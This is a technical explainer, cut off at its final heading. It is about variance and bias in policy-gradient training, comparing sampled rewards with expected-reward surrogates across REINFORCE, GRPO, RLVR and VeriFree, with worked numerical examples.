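# Expected versus sampled rewards in policy-gradient training: dense surrogates, variance and bias

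## How policy gradients learn from rewards, and where the noise comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well things went), and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely. Policy-gradient methods make this adjustment in small steps, each of which points, on average, in a direction that raises the reward. These methods go back to the 1980s, and much of the current training of language models on mathematics and code relies on them.

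Policy-gradient training requires a choice of what to use as the reward. The obvious choice is the actual outcome, but that may depend heavily on luck and may arrive only at the end of a long task. The alternative is a model's estimate of the expected outcome, given what the system did. Signals of this kind are called "dense surrogate rewards" because they stand in for the real reward and arrive at most or all steps. They are less noisy than actual outcomes, but the system learns the wrong thing wherever the model is wrong. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how noisy the ordinary signal is and where its noise comes from.

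### From the objective to an update

The learner starts in a state s, the information it has before acting, such as a board position, a set of sensor readings or the text of a prompt. It then takes an action a. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It has adjustable parameters θ, which are the weights in a neural network. The environment responds with a reward r and a new state, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Many set-ups multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The objective J(θ) is the average return from the start of an episode.

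Suppose for now that an episode consists of one action, and write Q(s,a) for the expected reward, meaning the average reward over everything that could follow action a in state s. For a given state,

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), and so ∇J(θ) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a),

because only the policy depends on θ. The learner cannot use this formula as it stands. The sum runs over every action, and Q is unknown; all that the learner has is one action and one reward. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, works through line by line. It turns the gradient into

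∇J(θ) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) = E[ r ∇log π(a|s) ].

The policy's own probabilities now weight the sum, so it is an average over the policy's actions, and sampling can estimate it. The learner acts once and multiplies the reward by the score, ∇log π(a|s), which is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more probable. A large positive reward moves the parameters far in that direction, a reward of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

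Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this rule REINFORCE and proved that its average update is the true gradient times the learning rate. The rule needs no model of the environment. Its last step replaces Q with r, which is valid because r averages to Q for any given state and action. Replacing r with Q is valid for the same reason, and the whole case for expected rewards depends on this.

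With longer episodes there is a complication. A change in θ alters the learner's actions, and through them the states in which it later finds itself, so one might expect the gradient to contain a term for the shift in states. It does not. The policy gradient theorem of Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gives

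∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a),

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s (with discounting, if there is any) and Q(s,a) is now the expected return. The proof differentiates the value of the starting state by the product rule. One part of the result contains ∇π at that state. The other contains the gradient of the value of the next state, since neither the immediate expected reward nor the transition probabilities depend on θ. Applying the same rule to the next state, and the one after it, leaves one ∇π term for every state along the way and nothing else. REINFORCE is then the special case that uses the actual return from each step in place of Q.

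Williams also treated the case in which a single reward arrives at the end of the episode. The update multiplies that reward by the sum of the scores of all the actions. This is still correct on average, but it was especially slow in simulations. Williams attributed the slowness to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". If an agent wins a forty-move game despite a blunder on move twelve, the update reinforces the blunder along with every other move. When rewards arrive during the episode, one can do somewhat better by excluding earlier rewards from each action's return, since the action cannot have caused them.

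### Baselines

Nothing obliges the learner to use the raw reward. It can subtract a number b, the baseline, and use (r − b) ∇log π(a|s). As long as b does not depend on the action, the average of the estimate stays the same, because

E[ b ∇log π(a|s) ] = b Σₐ π(a|s) ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = b ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to one, so the pushes towards the various actions cancel. The baseline may differ from state to state, and Sutton and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds when any function of the state is added. The baseline is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that is subtracted from an estimate to cancel part of its noise.

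A baseline does change individual updates. Williams considered a unit with two possible outputs, each with a fixed positive reward. Without a baseline, every update makes the output just tried more likely, even if it is the worse one. The better output gains only because its updates are larger. The unit therefore performs a biased random walk and may end up stuck on the worse output. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better output more likely.

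Williams could offer no analytical basis for choosing a baseline in 1992. The baseline that minimises the variance is b = E[r‖score‖²] / E[‖score‖²], an average reward that gives more weight to actions with large scores. With two actions, this formula weights each action's expected reward by the probability of the other action, a 1990 result of Peter Dayan's that Weaver and Tao restate in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2001). The less likely action gets more weight because it has the larger score. Most practitioners use the average reward, which Weaver and Tao showed is the best constant baseline for long-running tasks in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. In their three-state test system, the best constant was about 0.6 of the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very near the average at 0.99.

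### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Let ĝ be an estimate of ∇J, the true gradient of the task's objective. Its bias is E[ĝ] − ∇J, the difference between its average and the true gradient. Its variance is E‖ĝ − E[ĝ]‖², the average squared distance of single estimates from their mean. Its mean squared error is E‖ĝ − ∇J‖², the average squared distance of single estimates from the true gradient. The mean squared error equals the variance plus the squared length of the bias, so for an unbiased estimate it equals the variance.

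Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged, so more data can fix only the noise. Accepting some bias to reduce variance can still make sense when data are scarce. Discounting is a familiar example. Weaver and Tao describe how a low discount factor reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, because fewer distant, noisy rewards enter it, but also makes the learner optimize a slightly different objective.

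### Two options and 98 plays

A problem with only two options shows how bad the noise can be. Option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise the reward is 0. The policy has one parameter, a logit θ, and picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 it picks each option half the time.

The objective is J = 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p, and since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), the true gradient is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The score is 1 − p = 0.5 after a choice of A and −p = −0.5 after a choice of B, which is what Williams's formula for a two-valued logistic unit gives. Dayan's rule and the average reward agree on a baseline of 0.55 here. A single play then has four possible results:

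| Option | Reward | Probability | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | +0.225 |
| A | 0 | 0.20 | −0.275 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | −0.225 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | +0.275 |

The four estimates average to the true gradient, 0.025, but each is about ten times as large in magnitude, and 45 per cent of plays give an estimate with the wrong sign. The variance of the estimate is 0.25 × 0.2475 − 0.025² = 0.06125, where 0.2475 is the variance of the reward. The standard error after n plays is √(0.06125/n), so the learner needs about 98 plays to bring it down to 0.025, the size of the gradient itself. Even then, the average has the wrong sign about one time in six. Without the baseline, the learner needs 219 plays to reach the same point.

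The number of plays needed increases as the policy improves. This number is the variance divided by the squared gradient. The gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), and the variance is very nearly proportional to it too, so the number of plays grows as 1/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.9, it is about 277 with Dayan's baseline, which is now 0.51, and about 284 with the average reward, 0.59, as the baseline. This small difference fits Williams's remark that Dayan's simulations showed only a slight gain in speed.

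### RLVR and GRPO

Much current language-model training uses the same estimator with the same kind of baseline. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), the model answers a prompt, a deterministic program checks the answer, and the reward is a fixed amount if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The check may be an exact match with a known solution in mathematics or a set of unit tests for code. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most such systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid using a critic, a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that estimates future reward and supplies the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward,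 divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the answer. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones receive about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every answer receives zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 answers per question, but *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that even industrial-scale runs often use 16 or fewer, because generating answers takes a lot of compute.

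The group mean is not strictly a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the answer it is subtracted from. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore list GRPO among the methods that fail the independence condition, while RLOO, a similar method that averages only the other answers in the group, satisfies it. The subtraction by itself does little harm. With G answers, a reward minus the full group mean is exactly (G − 1)/G times the same reward minus the mean of the others, so the estimate shrinks by a constant factor and keeps its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, rescales different prompts by different amounts and gives extra weight to those the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Zeng and colleagues cite work that found this division biases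 the objective without improving results, and they leave it out of their main experiments.

### Outcome noise and reward spread

A policy-gradient update has several sources of randomness. Williams lists the input from the environment (for a language model, the prompt), the action the policy samples, and the reward, which can vary even for the same input and action. In an episode with many steps, the return also depends on later states and actions, which are also random.

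The two-option problem has a fixed input and no later steps, so the variance of its reward has just two parts. The first is outcome noise, the variance that remains when the option is fixed. It is 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, or 0.245 on average. The second is the reward spread, the variance in expected reward between the actions that the policy might take. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, each 0.05 from their mean, so the reward spread is 0.0025. The two parts add up to the 0.2475 used in the calculation above, and outcome noise makes up 99 per cent of it.

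Researchers call both of these things "reward variance", which is a serious source of confusion because a learner wants less of one and more of the other. Cho uses the idea of extra variance for outcome noise, where the reward is random even given the input and the action, and advises removing it by predicting the expected reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "reward variance" for the spread of a reward model's scores across the answers a language model is likely to give. They advise having enough of it, and warn in a footnote against confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates.

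Their reason is that a small spread makes the objective flat. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline gives ∇J = E[(Q − E[Q]) × score]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of this vector is at most the reward spread times the mean squared length of the score. In the two-option problem the two sides are equal: 0.0025 × 0.25 = 0.000625 = 0.025². If both options had the same expected reward, the gradient would be zero, however the individual plays came out. Razin and colleagues also prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the initial spread, averaged over training prompts, to the power −1/3. Cutting the spread by a factor of a thousand raises this lower bound on training time tenfold. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so the slowness it describes does not come from sampling noise and would remain if every outcome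 were certain.

How much of the variance counts as outcome noise depends on how the action is defined. In RLVR the checker is deterministic, so if the action is the whole answer, the realised reward equals the expected reward and there is no outcome noise. All the variation in reward between answers to a prompt then comes from differences in their expected rewards. If the action is a single token, there is outcome noise because the model chooses the rest of the answer partly at random, and a good token may belong to an answer that goes wrong two hundred tokens later.

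### Realised or expected, sparse or dense

The term "dense surrogate reward" combines two decisions that are better kept apart. The first is whether to reward the learner for the outcome that occurred or for the average over possible outcomes. The second is whether to give rewards at only a few steps, often just the last (a sparse reward), or at most or all steps (a dense one). The two decisions are independent, and all four combinations are in use.

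Basic RLVR is sparse and realised, with one verdict on each finished answer. Puckworld, a simulated task from Weaver and Tao's experiments, is dense and realised. The learner steers a puck towards a target on a plane and every tenth of a second receives minus the current distance to the target, which is measured rather than estimated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is sparse and expected. Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons between pairs of answers, and the model then gives each finished answer one score. One rater's verdict on one pair may be erratic, but a model fitted to many verdicts comes closer to the typical judgement. *DeepSeekMath* describes a dense and expected case called process supervision, in which a learned model scores the end of every reasoning step and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. Critics can also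 supply dense, expected signals.

The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. DeepSeekMath found that process supervision worked better than a single learned score at the end of the answer for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Learned models produced the scores in both cases, so the result is mainly evidence about timing and provides little about luck. An experiment that replaced a final checker with stepwise learned scores would change both timing and luck, and its result would not show which change was responsible. The two-option problem avoids this difficulty because it has only one step, so sparse and dense rewards coincide. The only thing left to vary is whether choosing A earns either 1 or 0 at random, or 0.6 every time.

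## Replacing an outcome with its exact expectation

Suppose that someone who knows the odds rewards the learner with 0.6 for every choice of option A and 0.5 for every choice of option B, regardless of the outcome. With the baseline at 0.55, choosing A gives the gradient estimate (0.6 − 0.55) × 0.5 = 0.025, and choosing B gives (0.5 − 0.55) × (−0.5) = 0.025. Both equal the true gradient, so the variance of the estimate falls from 0.06125 to 0. One play now gives the exact gradient, whereas the learner previously needed 98 plays just to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

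The variance is exactly zero only because of the details of this example. Replacing sampled rewards with their exact expectations reduces variance in general, but using estimated expectations introduces bias.

### The variance theorem

Let ĝ = (r − b) ∇log π(a|s) be the usual estimate, with a baseline b that depends at most on the state. Let ḡ be the same expression with Q(s,a) = E[r|s,a] in place of r. With s and a fixed, r averages to Q(s,a), so ĝ averages to ḡ and the replacement adds no bias.

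The law of total variance splits the variance of any random quantity into the variance of its conditional mean and the mean of its conditional variance. Here it gives

Var(ĝ) = Var(E[ĝ|s,a]) + E[Var(ĝ|s,a)].

The first term is Var(ḡ). In the second, r is the only thing that varies, and multiplying a random number by a fixed vector multiplies its variance by the squared length of that vector. Therefore

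Var(ĝ) = Var(ḡ) + E[ Var(r|s,a) × ‖∇log π(a|s)‖² ].

The replacement removes the last term, which is the outcome noise weighted by the squared length of the score. This term is never negative. Rare actions have large scores, so noise in their outcomes gets the most weight. In the two-option problem, the squared score is 0.25 for both options and the average outcome noise is 0.245. Their product is 0.06125, which was the whole variance.

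The remaining variance, Var(ḡ), comes from the choice of action. It is zero in the two-option problem when both options are equally likely, because the scores are +0.5 and −0.5 and the expected rewards lie equally far above and below the baseline, so both choices give the same gradient estimate. The estimates differ once the policy favours one option. At p = 0.9, with the average reward of 0.59 as the baseline, choosing A gives 0.001 and choosing B gives 0.081, while the true gradient is 0.009. Even so, using expected rewards reduces the number of plays needed from 284 to about 7.

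Adding a third option also breaks the symmetry. Suppose the expected rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the policy has one logit per option and picks each option a third of the time. If the learner uses expected rewards with the average reward as the baseline, choosing the middle option gives a gradient estimate of zero, although the true gradient is not zero. The learner still needs about 74 plays with realised rewards to get an estimate as precise as one play with expected rewards.

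A baseline is still useful when rewards are averaged over outcomes. Without one, the two-option learner at even odds gets +0.3 for A and −0.25 for B, and it needs 121 plays even with exact expected rewards, compared with 98 with realised rewards and a baseline.

In an episode with several steps, the theorem applies to each step's contribution, with the expected return in place of the reward. It does not strictly cover the sum over steps, because the contributions are correlated and the replacement also changes those correlations.

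Statisticians call this kind of replacement Rao-Blackwellization, after C. R. Rao and David Blackwell, who independently proved the underlying theorem in 1945 and 1947. The classical version, presented in Paxton's (2026) survey *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, starts from an unbiased estimate S of an unknown parameter and a sufficient statistic T, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the parameter. The conditional mean E[S|T] is also unbiased, and its variance is no larger than that of S. For example, the first of n coin flips is an unbiased but very poor estimate of the probability of heads. Its conditional mean, given the total number of heads, is the proportion of heads, whose variance is n times smaller.

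The proof again uses the law of total variance and does not require sufficiency. Sufficiency matters because it allows the statistician to calculate E[S|T] without knowing the parameter. A policy-gradient learner has no such help, because calculating E[r|s,a] requires knowing the outcome probabilities in the environment.

In a small enough environment, dynamic programming can give the exact advantage of every move. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips in an unintended direction, for a policy built on a language model with half a billion parameters. The paper then estimated the policy gradient from batches of 128 episodes, once with these exact advantages and once with GRPO's, which come from realised outcomes. The cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one (1 means the same direction,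 0 means unrelated) was 0.88 with exact advantages and 0.54 with GRPO's. After one update of a standard size, the probability of success rose by 0.0099 with exact advantages and 0.0057 with GRPO's. Part of this gap has causes other than outcome noise. GRPO also gives every move in an episode the same credit, and about 46 per cent of decisions received no credit because every episode in their group had succeeded or every one had failed.

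### Averaging over the action

The argument also works with less held fixed. If the learner knows Q for every action, it can hold only the state fixed and average over its own choice of action as well:

E[ Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) | s ] = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a).

This is the inner sum of the policy gradient theorem, which REINFORCE estimates from a single sampled action. Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) compute it in full in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*. Allen, Asadi and colleagues (2017) developed the same idea independently for finite sets of actions in *Mean Actor-Critic*. *Fourier Policy Gradients* (2018) mentions an earlier, unpublished draft in which Sutton and co-authors called it the all-action policy gradient.

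Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the full sum or integral over actions has strictly lower variance than the sampled version, unless the sampled estimate is the same for every action. In their example, the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0, and the expected reward for action a is ½ + ½a. The gradient with respect to the mean is 0.5, and the integral over all actions gives this value every time. An estimate from one sampled action has a variance of at least 0.5, twice the squared gradient, even with the exact Q and the best possible baseline.

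Allen and colleagues point out that a baseline has no effect on this estimator, because Σₐ ∇π(a|s) b is zero in every state, not just on average over samples. The method doesn't help with a deterministic policy, which has only one action to average over in each state. It helps more when a policy spreads its probability more evenly across actions.

Computing an exact expectation over actions requires a value for every action, including those the agent has never tried. Allen and colleagues prove that, for a given set of value estimates, summing over actions has the same bias as sampling one, but they warn that bias may grow in practice where the critic is inaccurate about untried actions.

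The mean actor-critic experiments used learned critics, so they test the method and the critics' estimates together. On Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, mean actor-critic averaged 178.3 points over training, against 157.4 for the best method that samples actions. On Lunar Lander the scores were 163.5 and 162.8, a difference well within the error. Ciosek and Whiteson report better results than existing methods on six simulated control tasks, but they also changed how the agent explores, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the averaging.

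Language models have vocabularies of 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, and the value of each possible next token is usually unknown. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a case where part of the sum takes little compute. They train a small model to reason, and penalise it as soon as its text so far becomes too improbable on average under a larger teacher model. A single pass through the teacher gives the probability of every possible next token, so they know which tokens would trigger the penalty and can average the penalty exactly over all possible tokens. They still estimate the later consequences of a token from samples. This method would not help in ordinary RLVR, because the immediate reward for a token in the middle of the reasoning is zero.

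### Averaging over the wording

Language agents have another source of noise. A model playing a grid game may write "I'll go left because the box is on that side" or just "left". The environment uses only the action, but the update reinforces every token the model wrote.

Chen and colleagues separate the two parts. Let y be the text, x the prompt and a the action that the parser extracts from y. The probability of the text is the probability of the action times the probability of that wording given the action, so the score is a sum:

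∇log p(y|x) = ∇log π(a|x) + ∇log p(y|x,a).

Given the action, the second part of the score, ∇log p(y|x,a), averages to zero because the probabilities of all the texts that express the action sum to one. According to their Proposition 1, dropping this part leaves the mean update unchanged and lowers the variance by E[Â²‖∇log p(y|x,a)‖²], where Â is the advantage. The reward already depends only on the action, so the learner averages the score instead of the reward.

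The proposition requires the advantage to be independent of the wording, given the prompt and action. This was true in the paper's set-up, where later prompts contained the action but not the reasoning behind it. If an agent rereads its own reasoning, the wording can affect what happens next, and the proposition no longer applies.

To measure the noise, Chen and colleagues sampled 48 texts in each of 24 FrozenLake positions. Wording accounted for 71 per cent of the average squared length of the score when the model wrote only an answer, and 97 per cent when it first wrote a rationale of up to 30 words. A second run with twice as many texts gave 69 and 98 per cent. These percentages apply to the score before it is multiplied by the advantage, so they are not shares of the variance in training. The model was also untrained, and 85 per cent of its texts with a rationale contained no valid answer.

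It is much less clear that removing this noise improves training. A model that writes freely cannot average exactly over all possible wordings, because there are too many. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a policy that reads a menu of actions and outputs a probability for each without writing anything. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it solved 44.4 per cent of test problems, compared with 32.0 per cent for a model that wrote its answers. Most of the lead came from a penalty that stopped the menu policy from favouring particular labels; without the penalty, it solved 33.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues also averaged exactly over the rationales of one text policy, which were few enough to enumerate. This brought the gradient's direction closer to that of the true gradient in all six comparisons, but a preregistered replication did not confirm the small gain in training.

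### VeriFree: paying for the probability of the right answer

Exact expectations usually can't be computed because they depend on an environment that isn't fully known. RLVR is an exception. After reasoning about a question, the model samples an answer, and this is the last random step before the checker scores it. The training program can read the probabilities the model samples from.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, built a method called VeriFree on this observation. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the answer and y* the reference answer in the dataset. Suppose that y* is the only correct answer, so that the checker pays 1 if y = y* and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for a piece of reasoning is then

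Σ_y π(y|x,z) 1{y = y*} = π(y*|x,z).

VeriFree samples the reasoning, appends the reference answer, and runs the model once over the text to compute the probability of that answer, which it uses as the reward. If the reasoning gives the model a 30 per cent chance of stating the right answer, VeriFree always gives a reward of 0.3, whereas a checker would give a reward of 1 in 30 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest.

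The gradient with a checker is

∇J = E_{z,y}[ 1{y = y*} (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x,z)) ],

and the gradient for VeriFree is

∇J = E_z[ π(y*|x,z) (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y*|x,z)) ].

The first term inside the brackets trains the model to reason in ways that make the right answer likely, and the second trains it to state the right answer after that reasoning. The two-option problem has no counterpart to the second term because its odds of winning do not depend on the learner's parameters. In VeriFree, the probability of the right answer does depend on them, so leaving the term out would bias the gradient.

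Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's single-sample estimate has the same mean as the checker's and no greater variance. To find the size of the reduction, let q be π(y*|x,z) and v the sum of the two scores. For a given piece of reasoning, the checker's estimate is v with probability q and zero otherwise. Its mean is qv, which is VeriFree's estimate, and its variance is q(1 − q)‖v‖². VeriFree therefore reduces the variance by E[q(1 − q)‖v‖²].

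The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the reasoning leaves the answer uncertain and close to zero when the reasoning nearly determines it. For example, a model that has just derived c = 33 will almost certainly answer 33. In such cases VeriFree removes little noise, and most of the variance comes from differences between attempts at the problem.

The experiments used three base models from the Qwen3 family, trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. The baseline was the same kind of training with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the verifier. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in fields from law to physics.

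| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained with verifier | Trained with VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

VeriFree did as well as the verifier at the two smaller model sizes and slightly better at the largest, where it also learned in fewer steps. Zhou and colleagues attribute the faster learning to lower variance, but the experiment cannot establish that because the verifier runs differed in other ways. The verifier checked whether two answers meant the same thing, while VeriFree rewards one exact string. The verifier runs also subtracted 0.5 from the reward for a badly formatted response and up to 0.5 for an answer whose length differed from the reference. The results are good evidence that a model can learn from the probability of a reference answer without a verifier, but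 only weak evidence about how much reducing variance helped.

Two ablations tested implementation choices on the smallest model. Removing the baseline lowered accuracy by more than three points, as one would expect if much of the variance lies between attempts. Splitting the reasoning from the answer by matching visible text made training unstable, because the reference answer could then break into tokens differently from the model's own answer.

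### Probability and log-probability

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses log π(y*|x,z) as the reward instead of π(y*|x,z). This changes the objective, because the expected reward from an exact-match checker is the probability itself, and the average log-probability can rank two policies in the opposite order from the average probability.

Suppose one policy always produces reasoning that leads to the right answer half the time. Another produces reasoning that leads to it 90 per cent of the time on half its attempts and 20 per cent of the time on the rest. The second policy is right more often, 55 per cent of the time against 50. But its average log-probability of the right answer is lower, at −0.86 against −0.69, because the logarithm drops sharply for very poor attempts and rises only a little for very good ones.

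The answer term also differs, because Tang and colleagues give it a constant weight of 1, while VeriFree weights it by the probability of the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues object that the constant weight can encourage bad reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that seven apples are left but the correct answer is six, the constant-weight update still trains the model to answer six after that reasoning. VeriFree makes this update small because the model gave six a low probability.

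The logarithm has a practical advantage for long answers. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so ten tokens at 0.5 each give about 0.001, and a page-long proof gives a number too small to be useful as a reward. The logarithm of that product stays in a usable range. Tang and colleagues designed their method for long answers and report that it matches RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers and beats ordinary fine-tuning on proofs, as measured by the likelihood of the reference proofs. Zhou and colleagues, citing earlier results, describe log-probability methods as consistently worse than training with a verifier.

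In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat both rewards as ways of combining token probabilities, and add others, including the geometric and arithmetic means. If a model is certain of nine tokens in a ten-token answer and gives the tenth, perhaps the only one that matters, a probability of 0.001, the product is 0.001, the geometric mean is about 0.5 and the arithmetic mean is about 0.9. Wang and colleagues warn that easy tokens can dominate the arithmetic mean, so that a model earns a high reward for empty reasoning, and they observed training collapse in this way. Only the product equals the expected reward of an exact-match checker, so the variance theorem does not justify the other combinations, though they may still be useful rewards.

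### When more than one answer is correct

VeriFree is equivalent to RLVR only if a question has a single correct string, but many questions have several. If the reference answer is 8/5, then 1.6 is also right, and the true expected reward is the total probability of all correct forms.

Counting only one form of the correct answer can favour worse reasoning. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5. After one line of reasoning, the model writes 8/5 half the time and 1.6 the other half. It is always right, but VeriFree gives a reward of only 0.5. After another line of reasoning, it writes 8/5 in 60 per cent of cases and a wrong number in the rest, and VeriFree gives 0.6. An exact-match checker would give the same rewards on average, so the problem comes from the definition of a correct answer, not from taking the expectation.

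Such false negatives, correct answers that a checker rejects, are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers accept on average 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 per cent were correct. Rule-based checkers are designed to allow for differences in notation, so a literal string comparison should reject at least as many correct answers.

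Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of adding equivalent answers to a set of 12,000 mathematics problems, and found only a slight improvement. This is reassuring for mathematics, where a model can soon learn the format of the reference answers, and VeriFree's answer term trains it to use that format. It is less reassuring for subjects in which a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

Model-based verifiers make errors too. Gupta and Joshi interpret VeriFree as accepting the false negatives of exact matching to avoid the false positives of a model-based verifier. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model acting as verifier produced 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives, while a rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4 per cent false negatives. In their synthesis, false negatives mostly slow learning and lower the final accuracy. False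 positives that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, and have caused training to collapse. The trade is therefore often reasonable, especially where references are short and predictably formatted.

### Why the baseline is harmless and the standard deviation is not

Zhou and colleagues use RLOO's leave-one-out baseline, with eight attempts at each question. This baseline is linear because it only adds rewards and multiplies them by constants. The expectation of a linear expression is the same expression applied to the expectations, so the mean is the same whether the learner takes expected rewards before or after subtracting the baseline. They apply the baseline only to the reasoning term. In the answer term it would average to zero over all possible answers, and VeriFree has already taken that average.

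GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is not linear. In a group of two answers with expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, only the first succeeds with probability 0.3, only the second succeeds with probability 0.2, and otherwise they tie. With these realised rewards, GRPO gives the first answer an advantage of +1, −1 or 0 respectively, so its average advantage is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The leave-one-out baseline gives the same three values and the same average in this example.

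If each answer instead receives its expected reward, the leave-one-out advantage of the first answer is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, as before. For GRPO, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the first answer's advantage is 0.05/0.05 = 1, ten times its average with realised rewards. If the expected rewards were 0.501 and 0.500, the advantage would still be 1, although its average with realised rewards would be 0.001. With two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in expected reward, however small, into a full-strength update.

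An experimenter who replaces realised rewards with expected ones under GRPO therefore changes the average update as well as its noise, and cannot attribute the result to variance alone. Zhou and colleagues describe their estimator as compatible with GRPO's normalisation, and the two can be combined, but the proof of equal means then no longer holds. Their experiments avoid the problem because neither VeriFree nor the verifier baseline divided by the standard deviation. Even with realised rewards, this division can do harm when outcomes are random, and experiments have linked it to overconfident predictions.

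The same linearity explains how a checker's random errors affect training. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, regardless of the answer's other features. Its expected verdict is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a right one. Subtracting the group mean cancels the common part, ρ⁺, and leaves the true advantage multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If the checker rejects 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 89.6 per cent of its size under a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact for advantages that only subtract the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation introduces another factor. Real checkers tend to reject particular formats rather than answers at random, so their errors can also change the update's direction.

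### The expected reward and the reward of the expected outcome

The theorem requires the average reward, but a model of the environment often provides the average outcome instead. Applying the reward function to the average outcome gives the average reward when the reward is a linear function of the outcome. Otherwise, the two values can differ, sometimes enough to change which action ranks higher.

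A gambler with wealth 1 is offered a bet that doubles it or cuts it by 60 per cent, with equal chances. The reward is the natural logarithm of the resulting wealth, so declining the bet earns 0. The expected reward for accepting is 0.5 × log 2 + 0.5 × log 0.4 = −0.11, and a learner that receives this value learns to decline. The expected wealth after accepting is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, whose logarithm is +0.18. A learner that receives this reward of the expected outcome learns to accept, and its training signal is noise-free.

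If the gambler stakes everything on the bet every round, then after 100 rounds the average wealth across many gamblers is about 80 million times the starting amount, but a gambler who wins exactly half the rounds has only about 1/70,000 of their starting amount left.

The gap arises because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Tang and colleagues want to maximise the logarithm of the reference answer's average probability over all possible reasoning. They cannot estimate this without bias, so they maximise the average logarithm, which is a lower bound. Averaging the probabilities of several attempts before taking the logarithm brings them closer to their target. The gambler's learner, however, is meant to maximise the average logarithm, so averaging the results of several separate bets before taking the logarithm would move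 its reward away from the correct value, from −0.11 towards +0.18.

Rewards with a threshold have the same problem. A program that passes nine out of ten tests on average may pass all ten on most runs and fail badly on the others, or it may fail exactly one test every time. If the reward is 1 only when all the tests pass, the program earns it on most runs in the first case and never in the second. The average number of passes is the same in both cases, so the model has to predict either the reward itself or the probability of each outcome.

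## Learning the expected reward from data

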